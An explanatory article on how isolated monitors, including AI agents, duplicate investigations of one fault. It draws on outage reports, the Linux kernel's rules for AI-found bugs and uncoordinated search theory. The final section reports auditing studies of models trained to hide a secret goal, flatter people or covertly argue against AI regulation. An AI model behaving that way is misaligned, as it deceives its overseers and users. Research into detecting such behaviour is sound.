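# Duplicate investigation by isolated monitors, and how to detect that they share an incident

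## Monitors, concerns and faults

In a large computer system, each service, such as sign-in or payments, usually has its own alarms and engineers, and some operators now give part of the monitoring to AI agents. When one defect disrupts several services, the engineers or agents monitoring each service may notice trouble in their own area and start looking for the cause. If they can't see each other's work, they may duplicate the same investigation. To avoid this, they need to recognise early that the separate alarms have a common origin, which is difficult because one defect can look different in every service it affects and two unrelated defects can look alike.

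### The basic terms

A *monitor* is an agent, automated or human, that watches part of a system and can open an investigation. Most monitors are simple programs. Engineers at Microsoft write automated "watchdogs" that file a report when a health measure goes out of bounds. *Dependency Aware Incident Linking in Large Cloud Systems* (Ghosh, Grover and colleagues, 2024) attributes 97.7% of all reports across five of the company's large products in 2022 to watchdogs. A monitor can also be an AI agent, meaning a language model that works through a task in steps and uses software tools. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes using agents to maintain ordinary systems from maintaining systems made up of agents. Both kinds of work can use monitors.

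A *fault* is the underlying defect or event that produces the trouble. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard account, a chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the service that users receive departs from the correct one. A fault can lie dormant for a long time before it causes an error. The failure of one component acts as a fault in whatever depends on it, so the chain can continue from service to service.

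An outage at the internet company Cloudflare followed this chain closely. In *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*, Jones reports that engineers were replacing the credentials that R2, the company's storage service, uses to log in to its storage machines. They loaded the new credentials into a development copy of the service by mistake. This fault stayed dormant because the old credentials still worked. At 20:37 the engineers deleted the old credentials. The deletion took time to spread, and about an hour later the live service began to lose its ability to log in. All writes to R2 then failed, along with about 35% of reads. Other products that relied on R2 failed in different ways. Image uploads stopped, log deliveries ran up to 70 minutes late, and customers' email-security statistics stopped updating.

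Observable effects like these are *symptoms*. They include errors, delay and odd behaviour. Odd behaviour matters most in systems made up of AI agents. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent that handles expense claims classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it. Every step completes normally, so an alarm that looks only for error codes would not go off.

Whether something counts as a symptom or a cause depends on which part of the system is being monitored. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a guide to how its reliability engineers work, gives the example of a slow database. Slow reads are a symptom for the engineer responsible for the database, but a cause for the engineer trying to explain a slow website. Two monitors can therefore trace one fault to different points in the chain of causes and each report a "root cause".

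*Root cause* is another name for the fault. Google defines it as a defect whose repair gives confidence that the event will not happen again in the same way. One event can have several root causes by this definition, as did the outage described in Epic Games' *Expiration Date 4-6-2021*. An expired security certificate stopped traffic between the game company's internal services. After staff renewed it, millions of copies of the company's launcher program, which had been retrying without pause, overwhelmed the service behind them. Later the online store began to show broken pages because of an unrelated software change made the day before. This problem surfaced only because the store had to add servers to handle the returning traffic. Epic concluded that there was no single root cause. The repair test is still usable for deciding which investigations to combine. A new certificate could not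 have fixed the store's pages, so the store had a separate fault and needed its own investigation, even though the outage had exposed that fault.

When a monitor detects a symptom, it records a *concern*, which is a note that something may be wrong, along with the monitor's evidence. The concern may be a false alarm. The *investigation* is the work of explaining the concern. At Google, an engineer checks whether the problem is real, limits the damage and looks for the root cause. At Microsoft, a report may go through several rounds of sorting before it reaches the right team.

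An *incident* is all the concerns that come from one fault, treated as one case. A *link* is a judgement that two concerns belong to the same incident. Organisations use the word "incident" differently. Microsoft's engineers, for example, call every report an incident, so research on "incident linking" at Microsoft is about links between concerns.

### Why monitors work in isolation

*Isolated monitors* cannot read each other's concerns, evidence or work in progress. Some of this isolation is deliberate, and some follows from how organisations divide work.

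Monitors can be isolated in effect even when their reports go into a shared database. At Microsoft, this happens because each service team sets up its own watchdogs with its own alert rules. Ghosh and colleagues report that on-call engineers there often examine connected reports "in silos". All the reports are in one central portal, but engineers are short of time during an outage and often don't know other teams' systems well enough to tell which reports to read.

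AI agents are isolated mainly for a technical reason. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*, and it tends to do worse as the window fills. Designers therefore split a long job among *subagents*, each with its own window. *Glite ARF* (2026), which presents a framework for research with coding agents, gives the example of a subagent that reads fifty paper summaries, so the subagent that plans the next stage does not have to carry all that text. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains that a subagent does its task and returns only the result. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) describes the drawbacks of this separation. The parent agent cannot see the subagent's working steps, the subagent cannot see the parent's context, and the parent often has to repeat the same information in several windows. Two monitors built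 as subagents of one parent would have no information about each other's work unless the parent passed it on.

Agents with separate context windows can still share information. In its documentation for the coding tool Claude Code, Anthropic contrasts subagents with "agent teams", whose members also have their own windows but share a task list and send each other messages. But Wang and colleagues cite evidence that redundant messages can distract agents without improving their results, and in the worst case a flood of messages uses up the system's resources.

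Agents may also work in *sandboxes*, closed areas where their actions cannot disturb anyone else. Glite ARF gives each task a separate copy of the project's files, which let up to twelve sessions run side by side on one computer. A monitor in a sandbox could change a setting to test a suspected cause without spoiling another monitor's test. However, the other monitors would not see the change or what was learned from it.

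Security is another reason to isolate monitors, because a monitor that reads every other monitor's notes also reads anything an attacker has planted in them. An attacker who gains control of one agent can use it to make other agents take unauthorised actions, and Wang and colleagues recommend giving each agent access only to the tools it needs. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) likewise describes systems in which each isolated unit gets the minimum permissions for its job.

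Privacy probably matters too, although the evidence is thinner. Logs can contain customers' data and details of a company's weak points. Ghosh and colleagues could not release their data or their trained model because of confidentiality rules. Those rules cover publication rather than sharing between teams, but companies would probably be at least as reluctant to share their monitors' logs with each other.

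Finally, an organisation may want independent judgement. Engineers have long protected systems by running a computation through several channels, and Avižienis and colleagues stress that this method depends on the channels failing independently. Identical channels are enough to protect against random hardware failures, but a lasting design defect calls for separately designed channels, because identical ones all share the defect. The same reasoning applies by analogy to investigators. Two people who read each other's notes may settle on the same wrong guess, and two copies of one language model may do so even without communicating, so isolation does not guarantee independence.

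### Three kinds of link

Microsoft's engineers record links between concerns by hand. Ghosh and colleagues built a model called DiLink to suggest these links automatically, and they describe three kinds of link.

A *duplicate* link joins two reports of the same failure. For example, when some network endpoints in one location malfunction, one report might describe an anomaly at those endpoints while another describes poor connectivity there. Sometimes two monitors track the same measure and both report the same jump in it.

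A *related* link joins two reports that have different content but a common trigger, where neither problem caused the other. In Microsoft's example, a failure in one region overloads processors or memory and also disturbs the routing of network traffic.

A *responsible* link connects a failure to another failure it caused. For example, a storage problem damages a database, and the products that read from it begin to malfunction. Ghosh and colleagues call these links notoriously hard to find, because the two reports may have no words in common and an engineer has to know which service depends on which.

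All three kinds of link place both concerns in one incident, but they affect the work differently. With a duplicate link, either investigation can usually stop. With a responsible link, the investigation nearer the start of the chain is the one to keep. With a related link, neither concern caused the other, and the investigators need to look for a cause common to both.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a company runs eight services, and a separate, isolated monitor watches each one. All eight services use the same credential to log in to the company's internal systems, and it expires at 10:00. Within ten minutes, each monitor has recorded a concern about a different symptom. In that time, a disk also fails on a machine that stores pictures, for reasons unrelated to the credential. The picture service's monitor records a second concern, bringing the total to nine.

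| Concern | Service | Time | Symptom | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sign-in | 10:01 | Users cannot sign in | Credential |
| 2 | Payments | 10:02 | Card payments fail | Credential |
| 3 | Pictures | 10:03 | New pictures do not upload | Credential |
| 4 | Search | 10:04 | Results leave out recent items | Credential |
| 5 | Email | 10:05 | Unsent messages pile up | Credential |
| 6 | Invoices | 10:07 | Invoices come out without totals | Credential |
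| 7 | Website | 10:08 | Pages load slowly | Credential |
| 8 | Support assistant (an AI agent) | 10:09 | The assistant answers questions about orders without looking them up | Credential |
| 9 | Pictures | 10:06 | Some stored pictures do not open | Disk |

The monitors do not have the information in the last column, so without intervention they will run nine investigations into two faults. In Microsoft's scheme, the first eight concerns are *related* because each service fails through its own use of the credential, not through another service's failure.

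The spread of symptoms is realistic. Hundreds of services used Epic's expired certificate, and the effects included failed logins, players dropped from live games, failed purchases and faulty internal tools. Epic's staff confirmed the expiry within twelve minutes. Unlike isolated monitors, they had a shared chat channel, which the company's incident process opened as soon as the first report came in.

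The ninth concern is also realistic. It and concern 3 come from different faults, but anyone who saw both and remembered Cloudflare's R2 outage would have good reason to attribute them to one. In that outage, a single credential fault stopped all image uploads and cut the success rate for delivering stored images to about 25%.

### False merges and missed links

A method for linking concerns can make two kinds of error. A *false merge* joins concerns that have different faults, and a *missed link* fails to join concerns that share one. The nine concerns in the example make 36 pairs. Of these, 28 share the credential fault and should be linked. The other 8 should not, because each pairs the disk concern with one of the rest.

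Suppose a method joins concern 9 to the other eight. Someone renews the credential, seven services recover completely, pictures upload again, and the company closes the incident. The disk is still failing, but the false merge has hidden that fault, and the company may discover it only when more pictures are lost. Ghosh and colleagues note more generally that independent faults can arise close together and that engineers need to examine them separately and promptly.

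*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes a similar case during a larger Cloudflare outage. A change to database permissions doubled the size of a configuration file, and the software that routes the company's traffic crashed when it loaded the file. Cloudflare's public status page, which runs entirely outside the company's network, went down at about the same time by coincidence, and some of the staff took the two failures together as signs of one attacker. The system also rebuilt the file every five minutes, and at first only some versions were bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which also looked like an attack.

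A missed link usually does less damage. Suppose a method joins seven of the credential concerns and leaves out payments. The payments monitor then spends time and money finding an expired credential that the others have already found. It may also do harm, for instance by restarting a healthy payments service. It lacks the evidence from the other seven services, which would have made a fault inside the payments service look unlikely from the start.

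No simple rule avoids both errors. Faults with a common cause usually produce similar errors, and independent faults usually produce distinct ones, but Avižienis and colleagues note exceptions to both. *Assess and Summarize* (2023), which covers linking reports during cloud outages, finds no direct way to identify related reports, because reports with the same root cause can have different properties and come from different services. In the example, linking all concerns recorded within ten minutes of each other finds all 28 true pairs but also makes all 8 false merges. A stricter rule that links only concerns from the same service produces just one link, a false one between concerns 3 and 9.

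## How one fault sets off several investigations

In the invented example, one expired credential led eight monitors to record concerns, each correctly reporting that its own service was failing. Duplicate investigations often begin this way, with monitors working as designed. A fault may spread through the system, or several monitors may measure or search for the same thing. The duplication continues when investigators can't see what others have already found.

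### Faults that spread

Services in a large system depend on one another, so a failure in one can disturb many. Ghosh and colleagues mapped 610 Microsoft services for their DiLink model and recorded more than 5,500 dependencies, or about nine per service. A fault in a widely used service has many routes to the others, although not every dependency passes on every failure.

The symptom changes as a fault spreads because services use what they receive in different ways. Suppose a database stops responding. A service that needs fresh data for every request returns errors at once. Another service keeps copies of recent data and seems healthy until the copies go out of date. A third keeps retrying, so its users notice delay and its processors become overloaded. Each monitor raises an alarm when the measure it tracks crosses a set limit. The first alarm may therefore come from a service that is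 far from the fault but has a strict limit, so the order of the alarms is a poor guide to the order of the failures.

In one case at Microsoft, a bug damaged calendar information in the group of products that includes Skype and Teams. This reduced the availability of directory information in Exchange, the company's mail system. Two reports followed, one about an unhealthy view of users' calendar events and the other about a drop in directory availability. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the reports' descriptions make them look independent. They also came from teams in different product groups, so neither team would have had an obvious reason to contact the other.

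An *alert storm* is a large number of alarms from different services, set off within a short time by one spreading fault. Storms are partly a result of good practice, because a team that held back its alarms whenever another service was failing might miss a fault of its own. But engineers then have to find the alarm closest to the original fault among all those from the services it spread to.

Ghosh and colleagues found that linked reports in five Microsoft product groups typically had a longer median time to mitigate (the time taken to restore a service to health) than reports overall. They attribute the difference to the time engineers spend linking reports by hand and to different engineers investigating related reports separately.

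The comparison shows only a correlation, and hard incidents may produce more links. A severe fault can take a long time to repair and disturb many services even if nobody duplicates any work. The way engineers record links could add to the effect, because they enter them by hand during diagnosis, when they see a need to. They may never link the reports of a problem they solve in ten minutes, but a problem that lasts all day gives them time to notice connections. To measure the delay that duplicate work causes, researchers would need to compare faults of similar severity and spread, some investigated jointly and some separately.

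### One defect in an AI pipeline

AI systems that work in stages have dependencies too, because each stage uses the output of earlier ones. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) counted the alarms that defects produced in one such system, which checked financial documents as part of an audit. They generated ten files, such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements, for each of 120 fictional manufacturing companies. They ran the system on clean documents for every company, and ran it a second time for 100 of them on documents with a single planted error, which made 220 runs in all.

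The researchers chose an immature system with two known defects. First, the system identified each document's type at the start but did not pass it to the next stage, the extractor. The extractor therefore looked for invoice fields in every document, including bank statements. Second, a later stage was meant to compare documents with each other but received no related documents.

The monitors worked at three scopes:

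- *Within-run* monitors looked for problems inside a single run.
- *Cross-run* monitors looked for runs that differed from the rest.
- A *structural* monitor checked whether the parts of the system fitted together, by comparing the number of documents the system should have processed with the number it did process.

One within-run monitor checked whether the extracted details had a basis in the document. It fired on every run, recording an average of 45.7 findings per run with a standard deviation of 1.0. Boston and colleagues trace these findings to a single defect, the extractor's use of an invoice template for everything. Over the 220 runs, the monitor produced 10,057 findings, about 96% of all findings in the study.

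Findings the study classes as cross-run were much rarer, appearing on 41% of runs, usually one at a time. They concerned incomplete extraction or a stage that took an unusual share of the processing time. Boston and colleagues attribute them to the missing connections between stages in general, so they can't all be assigned to the extractor. Still, an investigator who saw only a slow stage would have little reason to suspect that the system had lost track of document types, while one who saw the extraction findings would suspect it almost immediately.

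The extractor result is better supported than the 41% figure because the researchers knew the defect in advance and the number of findings barely changed from run to run. The 41% figure is harder to interpret. Of the 97 findings behind it, 74 came from the monitor of stage times, which the paper lists as a within-run monitor in its design but counts as a cross-run monitor in its results. The monitors that produced the figure also flag any reading far enough from the average, so they will flag some ordinary runs. The researchers did not repair the defects and repeat the runs to see how many findings disappeared, so their prediction that the 45.7 findings per run would fall to nearly zero with a working extractor is untested.

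The study also covers only one system, one audit procedure and synthetic documents. All the monitors were simple rules or statistical tests, and none used a language model. Nobody went on to investigate the findings separately, so the study measures how many concerns one defect can produce but not how much duplicate work would follow.

The planted errors made no detectable difference to the monitors' findings, because the system mishandled every document, with or without a planted error. If an engineer had linked every finding in a run to the extractor, nearly all of those links would have been correct, but the planted error would have remained. After repairing a fault this widespread, engineers need to check again for smaller faults it may have hidden.

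### Several monitors on one measurement

Monitors can produce duplicate reports even when a fault does not spread, as when two of Microsoft's monitors report the same jump in one metric. Customers and engineers may also report the same failure.

One fault can easily set off several investigations when teams set up monitors independently. Suppose the payments and invoices teams depend on the same database, and each sets an alarm on the database's response time, with a limit of 200 milliseconds for payments and 500 for invoices. When the database gradually slows, the payments alarm goes off first and the invoices alarm follows some minutes later. The two reports have different names, limits and times, although both describe the same measurement.

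Such duplicates should be among the easiest to recognise if each concern includes the exact measurement behind it. Investigators should not treat the second alarm as confirmation of the first, because both will be wrong if the instrument that records response times is faulty. The company could remove one of the alarms, but it would lose a backup in case the other failed.

### The same tools and the same bugs

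Monitors that search for faults in similar ways tend to find the same ones. Such duplication has become a serious problem for the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. People who find a security bug in the kernel can report it to a private email list, which gives developers time to prepare a fix before attackers learn about it.

Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a developer who handles these reports, on how the list changed. About two years earlier, it received two or three reports a week. Over the following year that rose to about ten a week, and the additional reports were worthless and AI-generated. By early 2026 the list was receiving five to ten reports a day, and most of them were correct. The developers also began to see cases every day in which two people reported the same bug, having found it with the same tool or slightly different ones. Tarreau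 said this had never happened before.

In May 2026 the developers changed their rules. On 6 May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed that any security bug found with AI should be public, arguing that a bug someone can find with ordinary AI tools is by definition not secret. Tarreau replied in *Documentation* (2026), a discussion on the kernel's public mailing list, that this was "only 99.9% true". He had seen up to three reports of one issue within two days. But he had also used such tools and knew that the results depended on luck and on how the user guided the tool, so a reporter who had done unusual work might have found something that nobody else had. Tarreau wanted an exception for such cases, although he admitted that most reporters wrongly believed their work was exceptional.

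Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, sided with Torvalds because of the number of duplicates. In a message that Tarreau answered on 8 May, he also claimed, without giving evidence, that modern language models feed their output back into the model for future runs, which would make any finding public. Retraining is probably not the main explanation for the duplicates, because it usually takes much longer than the two days within which some of them arrived.

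Tarreau posted the wording of a new rule later the same day, and Kroah-Hartman approved it on 9 May. The rule, now on the *Security bugs* page of the Linux kernel documentation, is that anyone who used AI to identify a bug should treat the bug as public, because in the security team's experience such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". The published rule omits Tarreau's exception and applies even when a reporter has valid reasons to think a bug is secret.

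The rule kept the *reproducer* private, because an attacker could use this program or set of steps to trigger the bug. The reporter should say publicly that a reproducer exists without posting it, and the maintainers, the developers responsible for that part of the kernel, can then ask for it in private.

Torvalds (2026) pointed to the new documentation in *Linux 7.1-rc4*, his 17 May announcement of a test version of the kernel. He wrote that AI reports had left the list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were using the same tools and reporting the same bugs. Developers were spending their time forwarding reports or explaining that someone had already fixed the bug. GamingOnLinux (2026) reprinted the whole message, in which Torvalds also said the private list made the duplication worse "because the reporters can't even see each other's reports". Only the kernel's security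 officers belong to the list, so reporters can send messages to it but don't receive those sent by others. Torvalds asked people who use AI tools to contribute more than a report, for example by writing a fix.

The developers have described the duplication but have not published a count of it, so it's hard to say how much of it comes from the use of similar tools. The growth in reports would have produced more duplicates by itself. A simple model shows why. Suppose the kernel has *N* bugs, all equally easy to find, and people send *n* reports, each about a bug chosen at random. The expected number of pairs of reports about the same bug is

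*n*(*n* − 1) / 2*N*

With 1,000 bugs, 10 reports produce an average of 0.045 matching pairs, while 100 reports produce about 5. Ten times as many reports produce roughly a hundred times as many matching pairs, even if the reporters have nothing in common. Similar tools raise the number further by concentrating the search on fewer bugs. If everyone's tools can find only the same 100 of those bugs, 100 reports produce about 50 matching pairs.

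Both effects were probably at work on the kernel list. The number of reports grew at least tenfold in two years, and the developers who read them believed that similar tools caused the duplicates. If a company assigns several copies of one AI model to look for faults in the same system, the copies may likewise find the same faults. They may also raise the same false alarms, because language models tend to make similar mistakes.

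The developers revised the rule again before the fifth test version of Linux 7.4. According to Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026), the fix and a description of any bug found with AI now go through the public process, without details that would help an attacker. The full report and the reproducer go privately to the maintainers, along with a reference to the public fix. According to the revised guide, keeping such a bug private "would protect nobody". The public description also lets other people who find the bug compare it with their own findings, although it can't prevent two people from starting to search at the same time.

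### Work that nobody else can see

Until an investigator publishes their findings, anyone else who notices the same fault has to start from the beginning, even if the investigator has already learned a great deal. The amount of duplicate work therefore depends on how long findings stay unpublished compared with how quickly other monitors notice the fault.

In the invented example, the sign-in monitor records its concern at 10:01, and the monitors for the other seven services affected by the expired credential record theirs by 10:09. If the sign-in monitor takes twenty minutes to find the cause and publishes only its conclusion, the other seven monitors will already have started their own investigations. If it finds the cause in five minutes and publishes at 10:06, the monitors for payments, pictures, search and email will have started, but those for invoices, the website and the support assistant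 will not. If it publishes a note as soon as it starts, all seven could read the note before they begin. They would still have to recognise that a login problem might explain unsent emails or invoices without totals.

Findings on the kernel's private list can stay hidden for much longer. Once the developers have a sound fix, a reporter or an affected company can ask them to delay its release for up to seven days, or fourteen in exceptional cases. This delay is in addition to the time needed to write the fix. Tarreau had seen three reports of one issue arrive within two days, so several people could easily find a bug before the first report led to anything public. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the original report and the discussion also stay confidential permanently unless the reporter agrees to release them, so a person who finds the bug later can see the fix but not the investigation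 behind it.

According to Phoronix's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List*, the security company Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative sent several vulnerability reports to the public list, apparently by mistake. Such reports usually go to a private list, so outsiders would not normally have seen that one of them was a duplicate. It concerned a flaw in the kernel's networking code that could give a local user extra privileges, and the developers had received a report of the same flaw from another source the week before. Phoronix does not say whether either source used AI, but two groups can find the same bug by different methods without knowing about each other.

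A shared list of concerns solves only part of the problem, because the most useful information is often what other teams have already tried and found. An engineer who opens another team's report may learn that payments are failing, but it would help much more to know that the payments team has ruled out a network fault and now suspects the credential. Engineers at Microsoft exchange such findings and record links between reports during diagnosis. By then, other teams may have spent hours on the same question. AI agents can duplicate work in the same way. In a project to write a compiler, sixteen agents all tried to fix the same bug.

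### Old faults that look new

Investigators who don't look for published results may repeat finished work. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a significant part of the security reports describe bugs that developers have already fixed. This can happen when someone searches an old copy of the code and finds a bug that no longer exists in the current version. The developers therefore require each report to identify the exact version it applies to, and they reject vague descriptions such as "latest mainline" (the newest version of the main code). They also ask reporters to check that the bug is still present in a recent version.

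Intermittent faults cause a similar problem in a running system. During Cloudflare's outage of November 2025, the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. A monitor that closed its concern at each recovery and opened a new one at each failure would have recorded one outage as several separate problems. A monitor could avoid this by keeping a concern open for some time after the symptom disappears. But if that period is long, a different fault may begin during it and be mistaken for the old one.

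A monitor can also keep reporting the same fault each time an AI system runs. In the study by Boston and colleagues, the structural monitor fired once on each of the 220 runs because the simulator had mistakenly counted hidden macOS files as documents. The monitor therefore expected twenty documents when only ten were real. The researchers had rated this monitor as high severity in advance, and their sorting rule sent every high-severity finding to a person. Of the 243 findings sent to people, 220 were about the hidden files. The rule greatly reduced how many findings people had to read, but it did not check whether findings had the same cause, so if each finding had gone to a different person, 220 people could have investigated the same harmless quirk.

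AI agents are especially likely to repeat old work, because an agent that starts with an empty context window has no memory of earlier investigations unless its designers supply a record. Suppose an engineer in the invented example renews the credential by hand for one day. It expires again at 10:00 the next morning, and eight monitors without a record of the previous day start eight new investigations. A record would save them most of that work and show that the engineer had restored service without fixing the automatic renewal.

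Monitors should still check that the old explanation fits. A network failure could also stop users from signing in the next morning, and a monitor that relied only on the record would attribute the problem to a credential that was still valid.

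## What duplication costs and when it is worth paying for

When eight monitors investigate one expired credential, seven of the investigations are usually wasted. But if the first investigator gets the cause wrong, another may notice the mistake before anyone acts on it. A company deciding whether to pay for a second investigation has to weigh its price against the chance that the second investigator will see something the first missed.

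### Counting the waste

Suppose *m* monitors watch a system. Each notices a particular fault with probability *p*, and each one that notices it carries out an investigation costing *c*. On average, *mp* monitors will investigate. The company needs only one investigation, or none if every monitor misses the fault. If the monitors notice faults independently, they all miss this one with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*, so the average number of investigations the company needs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. The expected waste is the difference between these two averages, multiplied by the cost:

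*c*(*mp* − 1 + (1 − *p*)^*m*)

Low waste can be a sign of poor monitoring. If eight monitors each have a 60% chance of noticing a fault, they run 4.8 investigations on average, and the expected waste is about 3.8*c*. If each had only a 10% chance, the expected waste would fall to about 0.23*c*, but all eight would miss the fault 43% of the time.

Real monitors rarely notice faults independently. An expired credential that breaks every service will probably alert every monitor, while a subtle fault may alert none. In the extreme case, either all eight monitors notice a fault or none does. If the chance that they notice is still 60%, the expected waste rises only slightly, to 4.2*c*, but the chance that all eight miss the fault rises from less than 0.1% to 40%.

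### Costs outside the formula

The formula covers only the investigations. Someone also has to read the reports, and readers may be scarcer than investigators, as the Linux kernel's developers found when duplicate AI-assisted bug reports filled their private list. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for both kinds of work. Five language models separately audited 50 tasks from BIXBench, a test of how well AI agents handle bioinformatics, for mistakes in the test itself. The five audits took less than 12 minutes and cost $14.38 in total.

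The audits produced 383 findings. Each model had instructions to combine findings that a single fix would resolve, but nobody combined findings across models. The researchers then spent just under an hour sorting the 272 findings that matched no correction already made by human experts. Of these, 24 were strong candidates for errors, and removing duplicates reduced them to five clusters. An hour of an expert's time probably costs more than all five audits did.

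Duplicate investigations can also lead to conflicting repairs, even when both monitors are right about the cause and either repair would have worked alone. In the invented example, suppose the sign-in monitor renews the credential at 10:20, and the payments monitor, having independently reached the same conclusion, issues another at 10:22. If the company's systems accept only the latest credential, the second repair cancels the first, and any service already using the earlier credential fails again.

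Duplicate investigation delays work on other faults. Suppose the company has only three investigators, who take concerns in order of arrival and spend 30 minutes on each. The concerns from sign-in, payments and pictures occupy all three from 10:03. The disk concern arrives at 10:06 and waits until at least 10:31 while the disk continues to fail. If someone had linked the credential concerns as they arrived, two investigators would have been free to look at the disk immediately. Duplicate work therefore does much more harm when investigators are busy than when they would otherwise be idle.

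### Searching without coordination

Isolated investigators can still find a fault sooner than a single investigator would, provided they look in different places. In *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination*, Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh (2015) worked out how much sooner for a simplified kind of search. In their model, one box in an endless numbered row contains a treasure. The boxes are in order of importance, so finding a treasure in an early box is more urgent. An adversary who knows the searchers' method chooses where to hide it. At each step, every searcher opens one box. The searchers can't communicate until one of them finds the treasure, which ends the search for everyone.

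A single searcher should open the boxes in order, and will find a treasure in box 1,000 at step 1,000. The *speed-up* of a group is the single searcher's time divided by the group's average time. Suppose 16 searchers divide the boxes in advance, so that the first takes boxes 1, 17, 33 and so on, and the second takes 2, 18, 34. They reach box 1,000 at step 63, which is a speed-up of about 16. If all 16 start at box 1 and open every box in order, they open the same box at every step and have a speed-up of 1.

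Searchers who can't coordinate do better by choosing boxes at random in a way that still favours the early ones. In the algorithm that Fraigniaud and colleagues devised for *k* searchers, each searcher does the following:

1. Open two boxes chosen at random from the first *k* + 1.
2. Open two more, chosen at random from the unopened boxes among the first 2(*k* + 1).
3. Continue in the same way, extending the range by *k* + 1 boxes after every two openings.

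With two searchers, each begins by opening two of the first three boxes, so each has a 2/3 chance of opening box 1. The chance that at least one of them opens it is 8/9. Each then opens two of the four boxes among the first six that it has not yet opened, so a searcher who missed box 1 now has a 1/2 chance of opening it.

The method works because a group can be nearly certain of having opened a box even when no single member is. If each of 16 searchers independently has a 50% chance of having opened a particular box, the chance that none of them has is 1 in 65,536. The searchers do better to move on when each has still skipped some boxes, because it would waste time for every searcher to make sure of opening every box.

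The algorithm's speed-up is

(*k*/4)(1 + 1/*k*)²

which is 9/8 for two searchers, 4/3 for three and about 4.5 for sixteen. For large groups it approaches a quarter of what full coordination would achieve. With 16 searchers, box 1,000 comes into range after about 118 steps, and one of them opens it about 104 steps later on average. The total is roughly 221 steps, compared with 1,000 for one searcher. These figures describe treasures far along the row, since nobody can beat a single searcher to box 1. Fraigniaud and colleagues also proved that no other method achieves a better speed-up without communication.

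Duplication slows the search but protects it against failures. If the searchers divide the boxes in advance and one of them crashes, nobody opens that searcher's boxes, and any treasure in them stays hidden. A small disagreement about the boxes can also leave some unopened. Suppose one searcher takes the odd-numbered boxes and another takes the even-numbered ones, but the second searcher's list contains an extra box by mistake. After the extra box, the second searcher's numbering is off by one, so both searchers open the odd-numbered boxes and nobody opens the even-numbered ones.

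Searchers who choose at random don't depend on each other in this way. If up to four of 16 searchers might crash, all 16 can use the algorithm for 12 and still have a speed-up of about 3.5 in the worst case. They also keep their full speed-up when their lists differ, as long as every list misplaces each box by only a small fraction of its true distance along the row.

An adversary is a pessimistic assumption for ordinary faults. Korman and Rodeh (2018), in *Parallel Linear Search with no Coordination for a Randomly Placed Treasure*, studied a long but finite row in which every box is equally likely to contain the treasure. Their searchers open only one box before each extension of the range, which grows by *k* boxes at a time until it covers the whole row. The best possible speed-up is

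*k*(*k* + 1)/(3*k* − 1)

or about a third of full coordination for large groups. A simpler version, in which searchers don't remember which boxes they have opened, does almost as well.

| How 16 searchers work | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| They divide the boxes in advance | 16 |
| They choose at random, and the treasure is in a random box | about 5.8 |
| They choose at random, and an adversary hides the treasure | about 4.5 |
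| They all open the boxes in the same order | 1 |

Korman and Rodeh compare the group with a single searcher box by box, so a delay in reaching an early box counts heavily. If only the average number of steps mattered, 16 searchers could ignore the numbering and each open the boxes in a separate random order. One of them would find the treasure after opening about 1/17 of the boxes on average, compared with half for a single searcher, a speed-up of 8.5.

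### How investigations differ from opening boxes

If the boxes stand for possible causes, these results suggest that isolated investigators should start by checking different ones. But several copies of one language model, given the same instructions and similar evidence, will probably start with the same cause, so their speed-up will be close to 1. A designer could give each copy a different starting point without letting them communicate.

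A speed-up measures how soon the first answer arrives, not the total work. In the example with box 1,000, the 16 randomising searchers open about 3,500 boxes in total to find something that one searcher would have found in 1,000 openings. The extra work may be worthwhile during an outage that costs thousands of dollars a minute. But isolated monitors do worse than the searchers in the model because they don't learn when someone else has found the fault, so they keep working.

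Investigators can also rule out many causes with a single test, as when an engineer checks whether payments fail on every network or just one. If there are 1,000 equally likely causes and each test rules out half of those remaining, one investigator needs about ten tests. Sixteen investigators who merely split the list of causes would each still need about six, so dividing the work helps far less here than it does with boxes.

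Finally, an investigator can examine a fault and not recognise it. A second look may therefore be the best use of an investigator's time, although in the box model opening the same box twice is always a waste.

### Protection against one investigator's mistake

Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in 2025, measured the benefit of pooling independent investigations. The researchers built an AI agent to investigate other AI models for hidden problems and tested it on a model they had trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. A single agent under realistic conditions found the goal 13% of the time, and it often got stuck on an early hypothesis. The researchers then ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

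The increase is large, but smaller than the number of runs might suggest. If runs succeed independently 13% of the time, at least one of four will succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten will succeed 75% of the time. Since a pool of many agents succeeds only 42% of the time, either the agents tend to fail together or the agent that combines their findings sometimes overlooks the correct one. We can't tell which from the published figures. Anthropic also cautions that the researchers used the same test while developing the agent, and that the problems they planted may not resemble those that arise naturally.

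More runs can't help when the method has no chance of finding the problem. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an investigating agent on 56 models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds. The agent ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's final guesses, up to ten, described the behaviour. With ordinary conversation as its only tool, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time on average. The rate varied widely between behaviours, because some, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation and others only in particular circumstances.

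One of the models subtly argued against regulating AI. The agent never identified this behaviour when it could only converse with the model. When the researchers gave it a tool that answers questions about a model's internal activity, it succeeded 88% of the time. A company that had paid for 16 identical conversation-only investigations would have received 16 wrong answers, and might have taken them as strong evidence that the model was sound.

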